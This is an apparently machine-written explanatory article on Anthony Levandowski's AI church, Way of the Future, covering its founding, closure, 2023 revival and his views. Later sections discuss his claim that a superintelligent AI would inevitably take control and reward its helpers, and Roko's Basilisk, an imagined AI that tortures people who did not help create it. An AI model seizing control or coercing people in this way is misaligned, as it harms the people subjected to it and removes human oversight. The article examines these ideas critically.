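# Anthony Levandowski's 2023 revival of Way of the Future, his church of artificial intelligence

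## The first Way of the Future, from 2015 to 2021

Way of the Future is a religious organisation that the engineer Anthony Levandowski founded in California in 2015 to worship a deity based on artificial intelligence (AI). Journalists have often called it the first church of AI. For its first two years it existed on paper and almost nobody knew of it. Levandowski publicly described his plans for it in November 2017, dissolved it at the end of 2020, and said in November 2023 that he was restarting it.

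### The founder

Levandowski made his name with self-driving vehicles. In 2009 he was a founding member of Google's self-driving car project, then called Project Chauffeur, which Google's parent company Alphabet later turned into a separate business, Waymo. Google paid him about $127 million for this work, according to court documents cited in a February 2021 TechCrunch report that Slashdot's *Anthony Levandowski Closes His Church of AI* reproduces at length. He left Google in 2016 and started Otto, a self-driving truck company, with three other Google veterans, Lior Ron, Claire Delaunay and Don Burnette. Uber bought Otto less than eight months later for a reported $680 million.

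The church made its first filing in September 2015, when Levandowski still worked at Google. Otto dates from 2016, though the design magazine Dezeen wrongly placed it before the church.

### What the filings said the church was for

In September 2015 Levandowski filed articles of incorporation in California for a nonprofit religious corporation. *Deus ex machina* (Solon, 2017) quotes its stated mission to "develop and promote the realization of a Godhead based on artificial intelligence". The church also aimed to better society by understanding and worshipping the Godhead.

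"Godhead" is an old theological word for God or the divine nature, and in the church's papers it means a deity based on AI. "Realization" could mean either discovering a Godhead that already exists or building one, as the University of Chicago Divinity School's *Deus ex Machina* points out.

The documents the church sent to the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) two years later were worded differently. Axios' *Anthony Levandowski's Church of AI has shut down* (2021) quotes their stated focus as "the realization, acceptance, and worship of a Godhead based on Artificial Intelligence". The AI was to come from computer hardware and software, an addition that favours the second reading, a god that engineers make. The word "acceptance" was also new. The Christian Post attributed the earlier wording to the IRS documents, apparently by mistake. Solon had already quoted it from the state filings on 28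 September 2017. On the same day, Hackett's *The Self-Driving Car Engineer Uber Fired After Google Sued Worships AI—Literally* (2017) reported that the church had not yet applied to the IRS for tax-exempt status.

Both texts rest on the idea of superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human at nearly all intellectual work. Levandowski expected such a system to arrive eventually and thought "god" was a fair name for it. Reporters in 2017 mostly used a related term, the singularity, which refers to the point in history when such systems overtake humans. Solon explained it as the hypothesis that machines will one day outperform all human capabilities.

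Levandowski's titles also differ from one set of papers to the other. In the California filing he was chief executive and president. In the IRS papers he was "Dean", as TechNewsWorld and PJ Media's *Ex-Google Executive Registers First Church of AI With IRS* (2017) both reported. The data service Siviq carries a copy of the church's first federal return, which covers the 2015 tax year and lists three officers, none of them paid:

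| Officer | Title on the return | Hours a week |
|---|---|---|
| Anthony Levandowski | Dean | 5 |
| John Gardner | Secretary | 3 |
| Lior Ron | Treasurer/CEO | 3 |

Ron also co-founded Otto. His title of CEO and treasurer seems to conflict with a state filing that named Levandowski chief executive. Ron may have taken over the office, or "CEO" may be an error for "CFO" (chief financial officer), which is more often paired with "treasurer".

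### How the church became public, and why some sources date it to 2017

Levandowski did not announce the church in 2015. It came to light because a trade secrets lawsuit had put him in the news. Waymo filed the suit in February 2017, accusing him of downloading confidential files and taking trade secrets to Uber, and in May Uber fired him for failing to cooperate fully with its own investigation. Mark Harris, a journalist writing for Backchannel, part of Wired magazine, found the church's California filings and published them on 27 September 2017. Other newspapers and magazines reported the story the next day. When Solon asked the church for more information, nobody replied.

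The corporation dates from September 2015, and both Axios and TechCrunch gave 2015 when they reported its closure. Accounts that give 2017 as the founding year seem to have mistaken the publicity for the beginning. The Next Web's *The case for an artificially intelligent God*, published on 3 November 2017, reported that Levandowski had "recently filed paperwork" to lead an AI religion, which would have led readers to assume that the church was new. The tax papers were new. An accountant signed the return for 2015 on 30 October 2017 and sent it in the following day, almost two years after the period it covered and about five weeks after Harris's article.

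TechCrunch made a smaller error when it wrote that the church became public through a Wired article in November 2017. That article was Wired's second, a long interview with Levandowski published on 15 November, seven weeks after the first.

### The planned institutions

In the November interview, Levandowski said for the first time what the church would do. Business Insider's *Ex-Google executive Anthony Levandowski is founding a church* summarised the plans as a gospel called "The Manual", public worship ceremonies and, probably, a physical place of worship.

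There is no good evidence that any of this came about. The church had a statement of its outlook by mid-November 2017, when PJ Media quoted from it, but it was only a few paragraphs long and fell far short of a gospel. One passage compared AI to a gifted child whom parents ought to teach right from wrong instead of locking it up for fear that it might rebel. A sceptical commentary carried by The Aquila Report said that the group had no worshippers, doctrine, scripture or rituals. But the commentary calls the church "newly incorporated", so it probably describes the autumn of 2017 and doesn't show what happened afterwards.

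The church's accounts are better evidence because they continue until it closed. On its 2015 return, which covers only its first few months, the church reported no charitable activities, income or assets. It had $175,172 in its account in 2017, according to TechCrunch, and exactly the same amount when it closed. Siviq's year-on-year comparisons imply that the church took in one dollar and spent nothing in 2019.

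A congregation that rented a hall or printed a book from its own funds would have left some trace in those figures. They don't rule out that a few people met in a private house, or that Levandowski paid for things himself. But nothing in the accounts suggests a working church, and outsiders who looked for one didn't find it. Greg Epstein, the humanist chaplain at Harvard and MIT, writes in *Silicon Valley's Obsession With AI Looks a Lot Like Religion* that he tried many times between 2018 and 2021 to reach Levandowski and never got an answer.

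### The trade-secrets case

Levandowski was in legal trouble for most of the church's public existence. Waymo and Uber settled their civil suit in February 2018, but the judge had already referred the matter to federal prosecutors. In August 2019 a grand jury indicted Levandowski on 33 counts of stealing trade secrets.

He pleaded guilty to one count, and prosecutors dropped the other 32. According to *Former Uber Executive Sentenced To 18 Months In Jail*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of California, he admitted downloading thousands of Project Chauffeur files to his own laptop as he prepared to leave Google in 2016. The count covered a single document, an internal progress tracker for the last quarter of 2015, which he admitted taking with the intent to benefit himself and Uber. He accepted that the loss could reasonably be estimated at up to $1.5 million.

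On 4 August 2020 Judge William Alsup sentenced Levandowski to 18 months in prison and ordered him to pay a $95,000 fine and $756,499.22 in restitution to Waymo. Alsup called the theft "the biggest trade secret crime I have ever seen". He delayed the start of the prison term because of the COVID-19 pandemic, and Levandowski had not begun serving it when Donald Trump gave him a full pardon on 20 January 2021, the last day of Trump's first term. According to Epstein, the investor Peter Thiel was among those who encouraged the pardon.

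### The closure and the gift

According to TechCrunch's reading of state and federal records, Levandowski began closing the church in June 2020, about two months before his sentencing, and it was officially dissolved at the end of that year, before Trump pardoned him. TechCrunch reported the closure on 18 February 2021, a month after the pardon, and some later accounts place the closure itself in February. Epstein, for example, writes that Levandowski "formally shut his church's doors" that month.

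The church's money went to the NAACP Legal Defense and Educational Fund, a civil-rights law organisation. Sources give the amount as about $170,000, "$172,000+" (Epstein) or exactly $175,172 (TechCrunch). The exact figure has the best support, because IRS data at Siviq lists the church's assets as $175,172 for 2019 and zero for 2020. Business Insider also printed that figure in February 2021, but relied on TechCrunch for it.

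The same data list the church's 2020 expenses as $33,674, less than a fifth of what they would have been if they included the whole gift. Siviq had not fully processed the 2020 return, so the gap may come from the way the service extracts its figures. The return itself should show how the church recorded the payment. Until someone checks it, the claim that the entire balance went to the Fund rests on TechCrunch's report, which drew on public filings and Levandowski's account.

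Levandowski told TechCrunch that he had been thinking of closing the church for some time. He said he was prompted to act by the Black Lives Matter movement, which grew rapidly in the summer of 2020 after George Floyd died in police custody. He wanted the money to have an immediate effect, and he chose the Fund because "it's doing really important work in criminal justice reform", as Slashdot quotes the interview. The dates are consistent with this account, since Floyd died on 25 May 2020 and the first closure papers are from June. They are equally consistent with Levandowski settling his own affairs. He had filed for bankruptcy that March, after a court confirmed that he owed Google $179 million in a separate contract dispute, and had agreed to plead guilty the same month. Nobody had touched the church's account, which held $175,172, for three years, which also suggests that there was little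 left to close.

Futurism, summarising the same interview, reported that despite the closure Levandowski still believed in the church's founding principles and still expected intelligent machines to do society more good than harm if people built them carefully.

### Between the closure and the revival

In 2021 most people met AI inside other products, such as search engines, maps and recommendation feeds. Generative AI, which produces text, images or other content on request, was still used mainly by researchers and software developers. ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022, let anyone with a web browser see how well a machine answered questions in ordinary language. Within months, news outlets, schools and parliaments were discussing the prospect of AI more capable than humans, until then a subject for specialists and enthusiasts.

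## What Levandowski announced in November 2023

Levandowski announced the revival in an interview on *AI IRL*, a Bloomberg Originals series presented by Jackie Davalos and Nate Lanxon. Bloomberg reported it on 23 November 2023, nearly a year after ChatGPT's release, when the episode was already available to stream. The episode covered AI and religion in general, and is described on TheTVDB, a television database, as a look at how AI "is inspiring entirely new kinds of faith".

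Other outlets mostly worked from Bloomberg's article and did not interview Levandowski. Slashdot's *Anthony Levandowski Reboots Church of AI* (2023), posted the same day, reproduces several paragraphs of that article. In them, Bloomberg's reporter describes a "renewed attempt at creating a religious movement" for the worship and understanding of AI, with a new church under the old name.

Levandowski had dissolved the original corporation almost three years earlier. He would normally have needed a new one to revive the church, though a religious group in the United States can operate without incorporating. Reporters did not say whether he had formed a new corporation, or whether Gardner and Ron, the other two officers of the first church, took part.

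### The purpose he gave

Business Insider's *Former Google engineer and Trump pardonee Anthony Levandowski relaunches his AI church* (2023) and DailyAI's *Levandowski relaunches his “Way of the Future” AI church* (2023) both gave the aim as building a "spiritual connection" with AI, with that phrase in quotation marks. But in the Bloomberg passage that Slashdot reproduces, the phrase is part of the reporter's summary of what Levandowski said, not a direct quotation, so he may have used different words.

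Nobody reported what such a connection would consist of or how a person would form one. DailyAI suggested that it would take some faith to ask a mysterious, all-knowing AI to solve a problem and then accept its answer. This was DailyAI's own idea, and Levandowski may have meant something else.

His remarks on the church's practical purpose are clearer, because several outlets quoted them directly. He asked how a person in rural America relates to AI, and "What does this mean for their job?" He said Way of the Future was "a mechanism for them to understand and participate and shape the public discourse" about how people should build technology. Business Insider paraphrased this as giving more people a say in how the technology is used. Levandowski said "built", which is more ambitious because it would include the design of the systems as well as their use.

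Suppose the person in his example drives a haul truck at a quarry. The church would first help the driver understand what AI can do, including whether it is likely to take over the driving. The driver would then join discussions, presumably with other members, and the resulting views would enter the public debate. If that debate went well, companies would build systems that improved the driver's life.

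The last step is the hardest to believe because companies decide what to build, and a church could influence them only indirectly, by persuading customers, legislators or the companies' own engineers. Nothing in the published quotations explains how Way of the Future would do that or answers the driver's question about work. Levandowski's forecast that people would have plenty of free time comes closest, but free time is little help to people who need their wages.

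He also had a business interest in the example. He was running Pronto, a company he co-founded that automates vehicles in mines and quarries. Many of those sites are rural, so he was offering a forum to people whose jobs his products might replace. The reports on the revival don't mention this.

Gizmodo's *Anthony Levandowski Rediscovers His Faith in AI* called his message "a little less mystical this time around", based on his remark about public discourse. That is a fair description of the remark, which sounds secular, but it doesn't show that he had given up on worship. Bloomberg's reporter still named worship as one of the movement's two concerns, although Levandowski doesn't use the word in any of the published quotations from 2023.

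### Why he revived it when he did

ChatGPT is the obvious explanation for the timing, and reporters pointed to it. In the passage on Slashdot, Bloomberg's reporter noted that the original church became public years before ChatGPT made AI a mainstream subject. Firstpost's *His AI'ness* (2023) went a little further, saying that the revival coincided with ChatGPT's surge in popularity and with turbulence in the AI industry. The turbulence was probably at OpenAI, whose board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, on 17 November and agreed to take him back within five days.

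Neither outlet attributed the connection to Levandowski, and no report found so far quotes him giving ChatGPT as his reason. He may well have talked about it elsewhere in the interview. The sudden public interest in AI probably played some part in his decision, but that is an inference from the dates.

DailyAI did report that Levandowski called the organisation a church because he believed AI would meet many of the expectations that religions have of God. This explains the name, but it would have applied equally well in 2017. EnterpriseAM, a business news service, offered another reason, that believers hope the AI will favour them once it is in charge. It supported this with a quotation from the 2017 interview, which it ran without a date among his remarks from 2023, so readers could easily have taken it for part of the new announcement.

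### "A couple thousand people"

Levandowski said the church had "a couple thousand people". This is the only published figure for its size, and reporters did not say how he arrived at it.

Most churches have an act that makes a person a member, such as baptism or signing a roll, but nobody has described one for Way of the Future. Levandowski could have been counting people who had joined a mailing list, followed a social media account or written to him after the publicity of 2017. Two thousand such names would be quite plausible for an organisation that newspapers around the world had covered.

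It would be much harder to believe that two thousand people met to worship. A congregation that size would be far larger than a typical American one, and somebody outside the church would probably have noticed it. When the first church closed, The Independent reported that it had no building and did not appear to hold regular meetings or rituals, so it could not have supplied these worshippers. The IRS lists characteristics that it and the courts associate with churches, including members who belong to no other church, regular congregations, regular services and their own literature. An organisation can be a church without having all of them, but Levandowski's figure is relevant to only one or two and does not show what the people had joined.

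Later reports gave the same number but applied it to something different. Religion Watch's *On/File* (2023), a newsletter entry about new religious groups, repeated the number in December, and Epstein did so the following year.

| Report | Date | Description of the people |
|---|---|---|
| Slashdot, quoting Bloomberg | 23 November 2023 | A "congregation", coming together to build a connection with AI |
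| Firstpost | 24 November 2023 | A "membership" that the church "now boasts" |
| Business Insider | 25 November 2023 | People the venture "already" has |
| DailyAI | 28 November 2023 | Like-minded people who support his mission |
| EnterpriseAM | Late November 2023 | "2k followers" ready to worship an AI Godhead |
| Religion Watch | 12 December 2023 | People the group has "already drawn" |
| Epstein | 2024 | People joining him "in a kind of worship" |

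DailyAI's version is the most cautious, since a person can support a mission without belonging to the church. EnterpriseAM's is the least reliable. It turned a loose spoken estimate into a statistic and described the followers in wording from the first church's tax papers. It also said the church had "amassed" them despite going unnoticed for two years, which seems to confuse the revived church with the original, whose first two years did go unnoticed.

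None of these outlets reported checking the figure with anyone but Levandowski. Even Religion Watch, a specialist publication, cited ZeroHedge, a financial blog, as its source. All seven versions seem to go back to the same remark in the same interview, so the repetition doesn't make the figure more credible.

There is also no basis for saying the church is growing, because nobody has published an earlier or later count to compare with this one. Two of the reports use the word "already", which only hints at growth.

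### Looking for the revived church

A working church ought to leave some traces, such as services, a text, a website, named officers or official filings. The coverage of the revival describes none of these, and none has turned up elsewhere. Some may still have existed, since a small group could meet online or in private homes for years without a reporter noticing.

The latest tax return that Siviq lists for the original corporation is for 2020, with none listed after the 2023 announcement. This does not rule out filings by a new corporation, because its returns would be listed under a different tax number.

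The new organisation might not have to file tax returns. According to the IRS's *Churches, integrated auxiliaries and conventions or associations of churches*, a church that meets the legal requirements is automatically exempt from tax and need not apply for that status or file an annual return. The first Way of the Future did file returns, on Form 990-PF, the form for private foundations. If Levandowski set up the new organisation on the same footing, it should have filed too, but there is no evidence that he set it up, or of how. California's register of corporations would be the best place to look, since a new religious corporation formed in the state would appear there whatever its tax status.

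In November 2025 ABC (2025), Australia's public broadcaster, covered Way of the Future in part of an episode of its technology programme *Download This Show*. The summary describes the episode as going "way back into the lore" behind the church. The current news in the episode was about Gloo, a company building a Christian AI under the former Intel chief executive Patrick Gelsinger. The producers evidently thought of Way of the Future as history, two years after its supposed return. They may have known no more about the revival than anybody else, so this is only weak evidence that the church did little in public.

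### What his motives might have been

People who read about the revival disagreed over whether Levandowski was sincere. The comments under Slashdot's post are typical of the suspicions. One reader wondered where the collection plate money would go, another objected to any religious exemptions, and several treated the revival as a joke. A reader who compared it to a get-rich-quick scheme admitted knowing nothing about Levandowski except the lawsuit.

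The tax explanation has the least support. A church's tax exemption is valuable, and donors can deduct what they give, but the first church paid its officers nothing and reportedly gave its idle funds to charity in the end. It also filed as a private foundation, which faces stricter rules than a church. This would have been a poor tax shelter for a man with Levandowski's earnings from Google. Nobody has published accounts for the revived church or reported that it asked for donations.

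Levandowski seems to have been serious about the church. He filed papers with the state two years before anyone noticed, and in 2017 he said that he was serious about starting a religion, Business Insider reported. When he closed the church, he could easily have dismissed it as a joke, but he stood by its mission, according to Futurism. Gizmodo's article on the revival added its own jokes, calling him a pope and ending with "Amen".

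Publicity is a more plausible motive for the 2023 revival than for the original church. The press found the first church without Levandowski's help, but he announced the second himself on a Bloomberg programme, apparently before it had done anything visible. *Pronto's Levandowski*, an InvestMETS profile for the mining industry, reads his remarks as a hint that he wanted more attention in AI than off-road vehicles could bring him. Its headline quotes him as hoping that the thing he is most remembered for "is yet to be created".

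Epstein, by contrast, suspects that Levandowski ignored his messages because he was working his way back into respectable technology circles. As a sign of Levandowski's success, Epstein mentions that the editor of Fortune planned to interview him at the magazine's conference in Aspen, and remarks that people busy promoting an AI god don't usually get such interviews. If so, the church was a professional embarrassment to Levandowski, and reviving it would have hurt his standing.

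Levandowski probably believed what he said about AI. He had held to the idea for eight years, through a criminal case and a good deal of mockery, and seems to have made no money from it. He may have been less serious about running a church, since the first one did almost nothing in five years, and a person can sincerely expect a machine god without wanting to run a church for it. He may also have chosen to speak in November 2023 partly because he wanted an audience and news programmes were looking for guests on AI, but he could have wanted an audience and still believed what he said.

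### His work since the announcement

Levandowski had other work throughout. Besides Pronto, he was chief executive of Pollen Mobile, a decentralised mobile phone network he had founded in 2021. In March 2026 Atoms, a company founded by Travis Kalanick, bought Pronto, and Levandowski moved to Atoms with it. Kalanick was his former boss and had been chief executive of Uber when it bought Otto.

On 6 September 2026 the Financial Times reported that Levandowski was leading the development of driverless taxi technology at Atoms (summarised in Popa, 2026, *Uber put $100m into Kalanick's Atoms, which hired Levandowski*). People familiar with the plans and current and former staff of Atoms and Uber told the newspaper that the two companies had held preliminary talks about running the technology on Uber's network. Uber declined to comment. It had invested $100 million in Atoms, even though the trade-secrets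 case over Levandowski had cost it close to $350 million and contributed to Kalanick's removal.

Atoms denied the report. It called itself an industrial software company and said it had "no plans to enter the saturated robotaxi market". It also said that Uber was a partner and might use Atoms technology in its ride-hailing business, which Popa noted seemed at odds with the denial. Nothing published by then established whether Levandowski was building robotaxis again.

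## His claims about AI in 2017 and in 2023 compared

Levandowski's published views on what AI will become come from his Wired interview of November 2017 and his appearance on *AI IRL* six years later. Patheos' *The Church of Artificial Intelligence Develops Its Theology* (2017), a critical Christian blog post, is the fullest independent record of the Wired interview and quotes it at length. The quotations from *AI IRL* total only a few sentences, most of them in DailyAI and Business Insider.

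| Question | 2017 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Will AI surpass humans? | Yes, inevitably, but not within a year | Yes, inevitably (in paraphrase only) |
| Why call it a god? | It will be vastly more intelligent than any human | It will see and know everything, and may guide people |
| Who will be in charge? | The AI | No published statement |
| What should people do? | Welcome it, treat it well, help to raise it, spread the word | Understand the technology and join the debate over how to build it |
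| What good will it bring? | Better care of the planet | Free time, entertainment, perhaps a "Heaven on Earth" |

### The 2017 argument

The church's manifesto, which Big Think quotes, held that intelligence is "not rooted in biology". Evolution had produced one kind, and engineers would eventually produce another without the brain's limits, such as slowness and inaccurate copying of data. They could then scale it up beyond anything a brain can do. Gizmodo quoted Levandowski in 2017 as saying this was "guaranteed to happen", though he told Wired that most people would dismiss it as science fiction.

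Levandowski said that humans run the planet because they are smarter than other animals and can build tools and apply rules. If something much smarter came along, he said, control would pass to it. He called this shift, from control by humans alone to control by humans and machines, the "Transition", a term he preferred to "singularity".

Accounts of the church's website differ on how much control humans would keep. Brown's *Ex-Google Employee Says His A.I. Religion Will Start* described the goal as a symbiotic relationship between people and machines, while Eternity News' *One robot to rule us all* described a handover from people to machines. In the interview, Levandowski spoke of control passing "from humans to whatever", according to Patheos, and imagined the AI telling people "I'm in charge".

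He thought force would be useless against such a machine because it would be "stronger than any chains you could put on", as Gizmodo quoted him. He also thought it would decide for itself how to develop. *Plan B for Strong AI* (Bess, 2020) describes how people usually imagine this happening. Many experts believe that once machines match humans in general ability, they could start improving themselves in accelerating cycles, with human help or on their own initiative.

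"At least we can decide how we act around it," Levandowski said of AI, as Business Insider reported in 2017. He compared the choice to being a pet or being livestock. People give pets food, medical care and entertainment, but they are less kind to an animal that bites. So he hoped that the AI would see humans as "beloved elders", look after them and let them keep their rights. He also wanted it to know who had helped it, and according to Patheos he expected it to favour those people.

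His argument that a smarter AI would end up in charge is weaker than he made it sound. Other animals never designed humans or chose whether to let them exist, whereas people build AI, supply its electricity and decide what to connect it to. People might still give up control without meaning to, by handing over one decision after another because the machine decides better. That is the most plausible version of the Transition, but it isn't guaranteed, because it depends on what people do.

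Levandowski was vague about when the Transition would come. He told Wired that it was "not next week or next year", while Big Think quotes the phrase "relatively soon". He also said that it would come "before we go to Mars", which Brown compared with Elon Musk's plan to start sending people there by 2024. Nobody has gone yet, so the prediction hasn't failed, but it is hard to test because its deadline moves whenever a Mars mission is delayed.

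By late 2026 some forecasters expected smarter-than-human AI very soon. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in the AI Futures Project's *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, all think that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down. They give a 35–65% chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance that AI able to replace researchers arrives in 2027 at somewhat under 50% and notes that there are many sceptics. None of these milestones requires anything like the machine "a billion times smarter" than a human that Levandowski described.

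### The 2023 argument

In 2023 Levandowski put more weight on what AI would do for people. According to Business Insider, he said engineers were creating things that can "see everything, be everywhere, know everything" and "maybe help us ..." as God would. DailyAI quotes him as saying the result could be what other religions call "Heaven on Earth". EnterpriseAM reported that he expected AI to give moral, ethical and existential guidance.

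In 2017 he had also talked about AI as something that engineers were going to create, while in 2023 he talked about things "we're actually creating". He was still cautious about the benefits, using "maybe" when he said it would help and "has the potential to" when he spoke of heaven. EnterpriseAM dropped part of this caution when it quoted him as saying that AI can already see and know everything.

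Levandowski's 2017 and 2023 arguments partly overlap. Intelligence was still part of his case in 2023, when DailyAI paraphrased him as saying that an AI many times smarter than humans would give religion's idea of God a physical form. In 2017 he had already promised a god that people could talk to and "know that it's listening", as Patheos quotes him.

No machine could know everything, but one with access to the world's phones, cameras and records could know far more than any person. The difference between that and knowing everything might not matter to someone asking it for advice. Such a machine would also be the most complete surveillance system ever built. Unlike someone confessing to God, a believer confessing to it would have to consider which company stores the confession, and the published quotations don't cover who would own or run the machine.

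The heaven Levandowski described in 2023 is modest by religious standards. He mentioned free time and said that "entertainment is going to be amazing". Two years earlier, European Academy of Religion and Society's *The Way of the Future is now a thing of the past* had criticized the first church for offering no hope of eternal bliss, only a way to stop AI from making life on Earth hellish. His 2023 remarks offer some hope, but of something closer to a comfortable retirement. Matthew Ichihashi Potts, a minister and professor of Christian morals at Harvard, argues in Harvard Gazette's *It may be neither higher nor intelligence* that religion exists to help people come to terms with suffering and death, and that more powerful AI won't change the need for it. Levandowski could answer that AI may cure diseases and lengthen lives, but that would only postpone the problem Potts describes.

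Some people who build AI are much less cheerful about it than Levandowski. Gilman (2026), in *Immanentizing the Eschaton, Nerd Edition*, reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at the AI company Anthropic, put the odds of human extinction this decade above 10%. Gilman also reports criticism that this estimate has no visible basis. He interviews Kevin Kelly, the founding editor of Wired, who refuses to believe in either an AI heaven or an AI hell. Levandowski's word "potential" leaves room for a bad outcome, but the published remarks from 2023 don't mention one.

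### Does great intelligence make something a god?

In 2017 Levandowski defended the word "god" by asking, if something were a billion times smarter than the smartest human, "what else are you going to ..." It could also be called a superintelligence. He had already dropped part of the word's usual meaning by saying that his god would not make lightning or cause hurricanes.

The best defence of calling AI a "god" is that people have used the word for lesser beings than the creator of the universe. The European Academy of Religion and Society compared Levandowski's AI to the petty, hard-to-please gods of pagan Europe. It meant this as a criticism, but the comparison supports his use of the word. If Zeus counts as a god, a machine that knows far more than people and has real power over their lives might count too.

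Brian Wilson, a historian of American religion, told TechNewsWorld's *The Rise of AI* that a superintelligent computer would still have to show something transcendent, and asked what kind of wisdom it would offer. Robert Cummings Neville, a philosopher and theologian at Boston University, saw no reason in principle why AI couldn't have a place in religion, but he couldn't tell whether the church wanted to worship AI or use it to model ultimate realities such as God or the Dao.

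Worshipping an AI is harder to justify than calling it a god. Intelligence helps a being reach its goals, whatever they are, so a brilliant tyrant may be worth obeying out of prudence without deserving devotion. Jews, Christians and Muslims worship a God they believe to be good as well as all-knowing. Levandowski's 2023 list of godlike qualities includes knowledge and presence but not goodness. Patheos objected that a machine cannot love, be righteous or save anyone, and AI and Faith asks whether people will mistake intelligence for wisdom. Epstein told the Harvard Gazette that there is a danger in "projecting divine goodness" onto what is really a huge economic force aimed at selling more products and dominating more markets.

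Levandowski's best answer would be that people can make the machine good. If it understood human needs better than anyone and reliably acted on them, its followers would have evidence that it was good, while other believers have to take their god's goodness on trust. This is a fair reply, but it makes worship depend on how the machine turns out, which a church founded before the machine exists can't yet judge.

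Patheos also called the project idolatry, because people would be making a god themselves and then fearing it. For a Christian who thinks only the creator deserves worship, no improvement to the machine could answer that objection. Other people may care more about what a god is like than where it came from.

### Why would it care how people had treated it?

Eternity News quotes the church's website as suggesting that "it may be important for machines to see who is friendly to their cause". This assumes that a superintelligence would have something like gratitude. Humans feel gratitude and resentment because their ancestors lived in groups, where they benefited from rewarding helpers and punishing cheats. A machine need not have either feeling. Once in control, it would also gain nothing by rewarding past help, since it would already have the benefit.

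The comparison with animals has the same weakness. Whether an animal is a pet or livestock depends mostly on what humans want from it, and good behaviour does little to change that. People eat sheep, which rarely bite anyone, and keep cats as pets even though they scratch the furniture. If the comparison holds, people's fate under a superintelligence would depend far more on its goals than on their behaviour.

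One decent reply is that a superintelligence might expect to meet a stronger one some day, and so might want a general custom of treating earlier minds well, which is possible but very speculative. A better reply is that AI systems learn from human writing, which is full of loyalty, promises and thanks, and may pick up those attitudes from it. The church's comparison of AI to a gifted child relies on the same idea. Levandowski told Wired, as quoted by Gizmodo, that he didn't expect an AI treated aggressively to be friendly "when the tables are turned".

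If the reply is right, though, training is the treatment that matters most, so the engineers matter more than anyone else, and a worshipper with no part in training would contribute very little. Lifland and colleagues say that companies are not on track to give even an AI that could take over their research the aims they intend. A machine with the wrong aims might not favor people who had been friendly to it. If it could read people's motives, it would also notice that some of them had been friendly to protect themselves.

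### From accepting a ruler to shaping a technology

Gizmodo objected in 2017 that Levandowski was asking people to accept their place as inferior to an AI Godhead instead of warning them about the responsibility of building one. The writer rejected the choice between being a pet and being livestock, and did not believe it was too late to avoid both. In response to Levandowski's comparison of AI to a child, the writer argued that parents encourage a difficult child and set reasonable boundaries but don't worship it.

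In Levandowski's defence, a person can admit that a machine is smarter without admitting to being worth less, and he did ask for respect and rights for humans. But those rights would last only as long as the machine chose to honour them, so they would be more like favours. Gizmodo's point about parents is also strong. Boundaries help most while a child is small, and Levandowski himself described AI as still at that stage, whereas his remark about chains applies to a more advanced AI.

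By 2023 he was describing the church as a way for ordinary people to shape the public debate about how to build technology. He had wanted to influence the design of AI from the start, even when he spoke of accepting it as a ruler. "We're in the process of raising a god," he told Wired, and people should think through the right way to do it. Brown reported that the church's website promised open-source research projects, simulations and data sets for the AI to learn from. He still had that aim when he closed the church.

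The idea of raising a god is in some tension with the claim that it will decide how it evolves. The two are compatible if human influence comes early and then fades, as parents' influence on their children does.

Levandowski's means changed more than his aim between 2017 and 2023. In 2017 the church itself was going to work on the machine, and Gizmodo noted that he was open to the church helping to build one. In 2023 its members would instead try to influence what other people built. This approach is closer to ordinary politics and a little closer to the position of Musk, who said in 2017 that Levandowski "should absolutely not be allowed to develop digital superintelligence" and who, in Brown's account, seemed to favour a government regulator.

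In the 2023 quotations, Levandowski doesn't mention the Transition, the pets, the livestock or the machine that remembers its friends. He may have dropped these ideas, decided that they would put off a general audience, or repeated them in the interview and had reporters leave them out. A machine could easily both guide people as God would and be in charge of them. If he had renounced the idea of a machine ruler, at least one reporter would probably have mentioned it, because the idea had made him notorious. The published remarks show a change of emphasis, but there are too few of them to show a change of belief.

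### Fear and hope

Epstein writes that Way of the Future may have been the most formal attempt to organise a community of believers around "the fear of an all-powerful artificial divinity". He considers Roko's Basilisk, a thought experiment posted on the internet forum LessWrong, larger and more influential. It concerns a future AI that aims to do as much good as possible, and therefore to exist as soon as possible. To give people a reason to hurry, it tortures everyone who knew that it might exist and did not do their utmost to create it. The European Academy of Religion and Society similarly called the church a "fear-induced religion".

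Levandowski's language was mostly hopeful. He called raising a god "a tremendous opportunity", and Patheos quotes him telling Wired that he didn't want people to find the church "silly or scary". Big Think quotes "decrease fear of the unknown" as one of the church's stated aims. He also expected a superintelligence to look after the planet better than humans do.

The 2017 argument depends on fear, since nobody would hope to be a pet unless the alternative were worse. A machine that favours those who helped it also resembles a milder Basilisk, with rewards in place of torture. Epstein's reading therefore fits the first church fairly well, even if Levandowski would have disliked it. It fits the revival less well, because the one 2023 remark by Levandowski that Epstein quotes is about a machine that may help and guide people, and it contains no threat.
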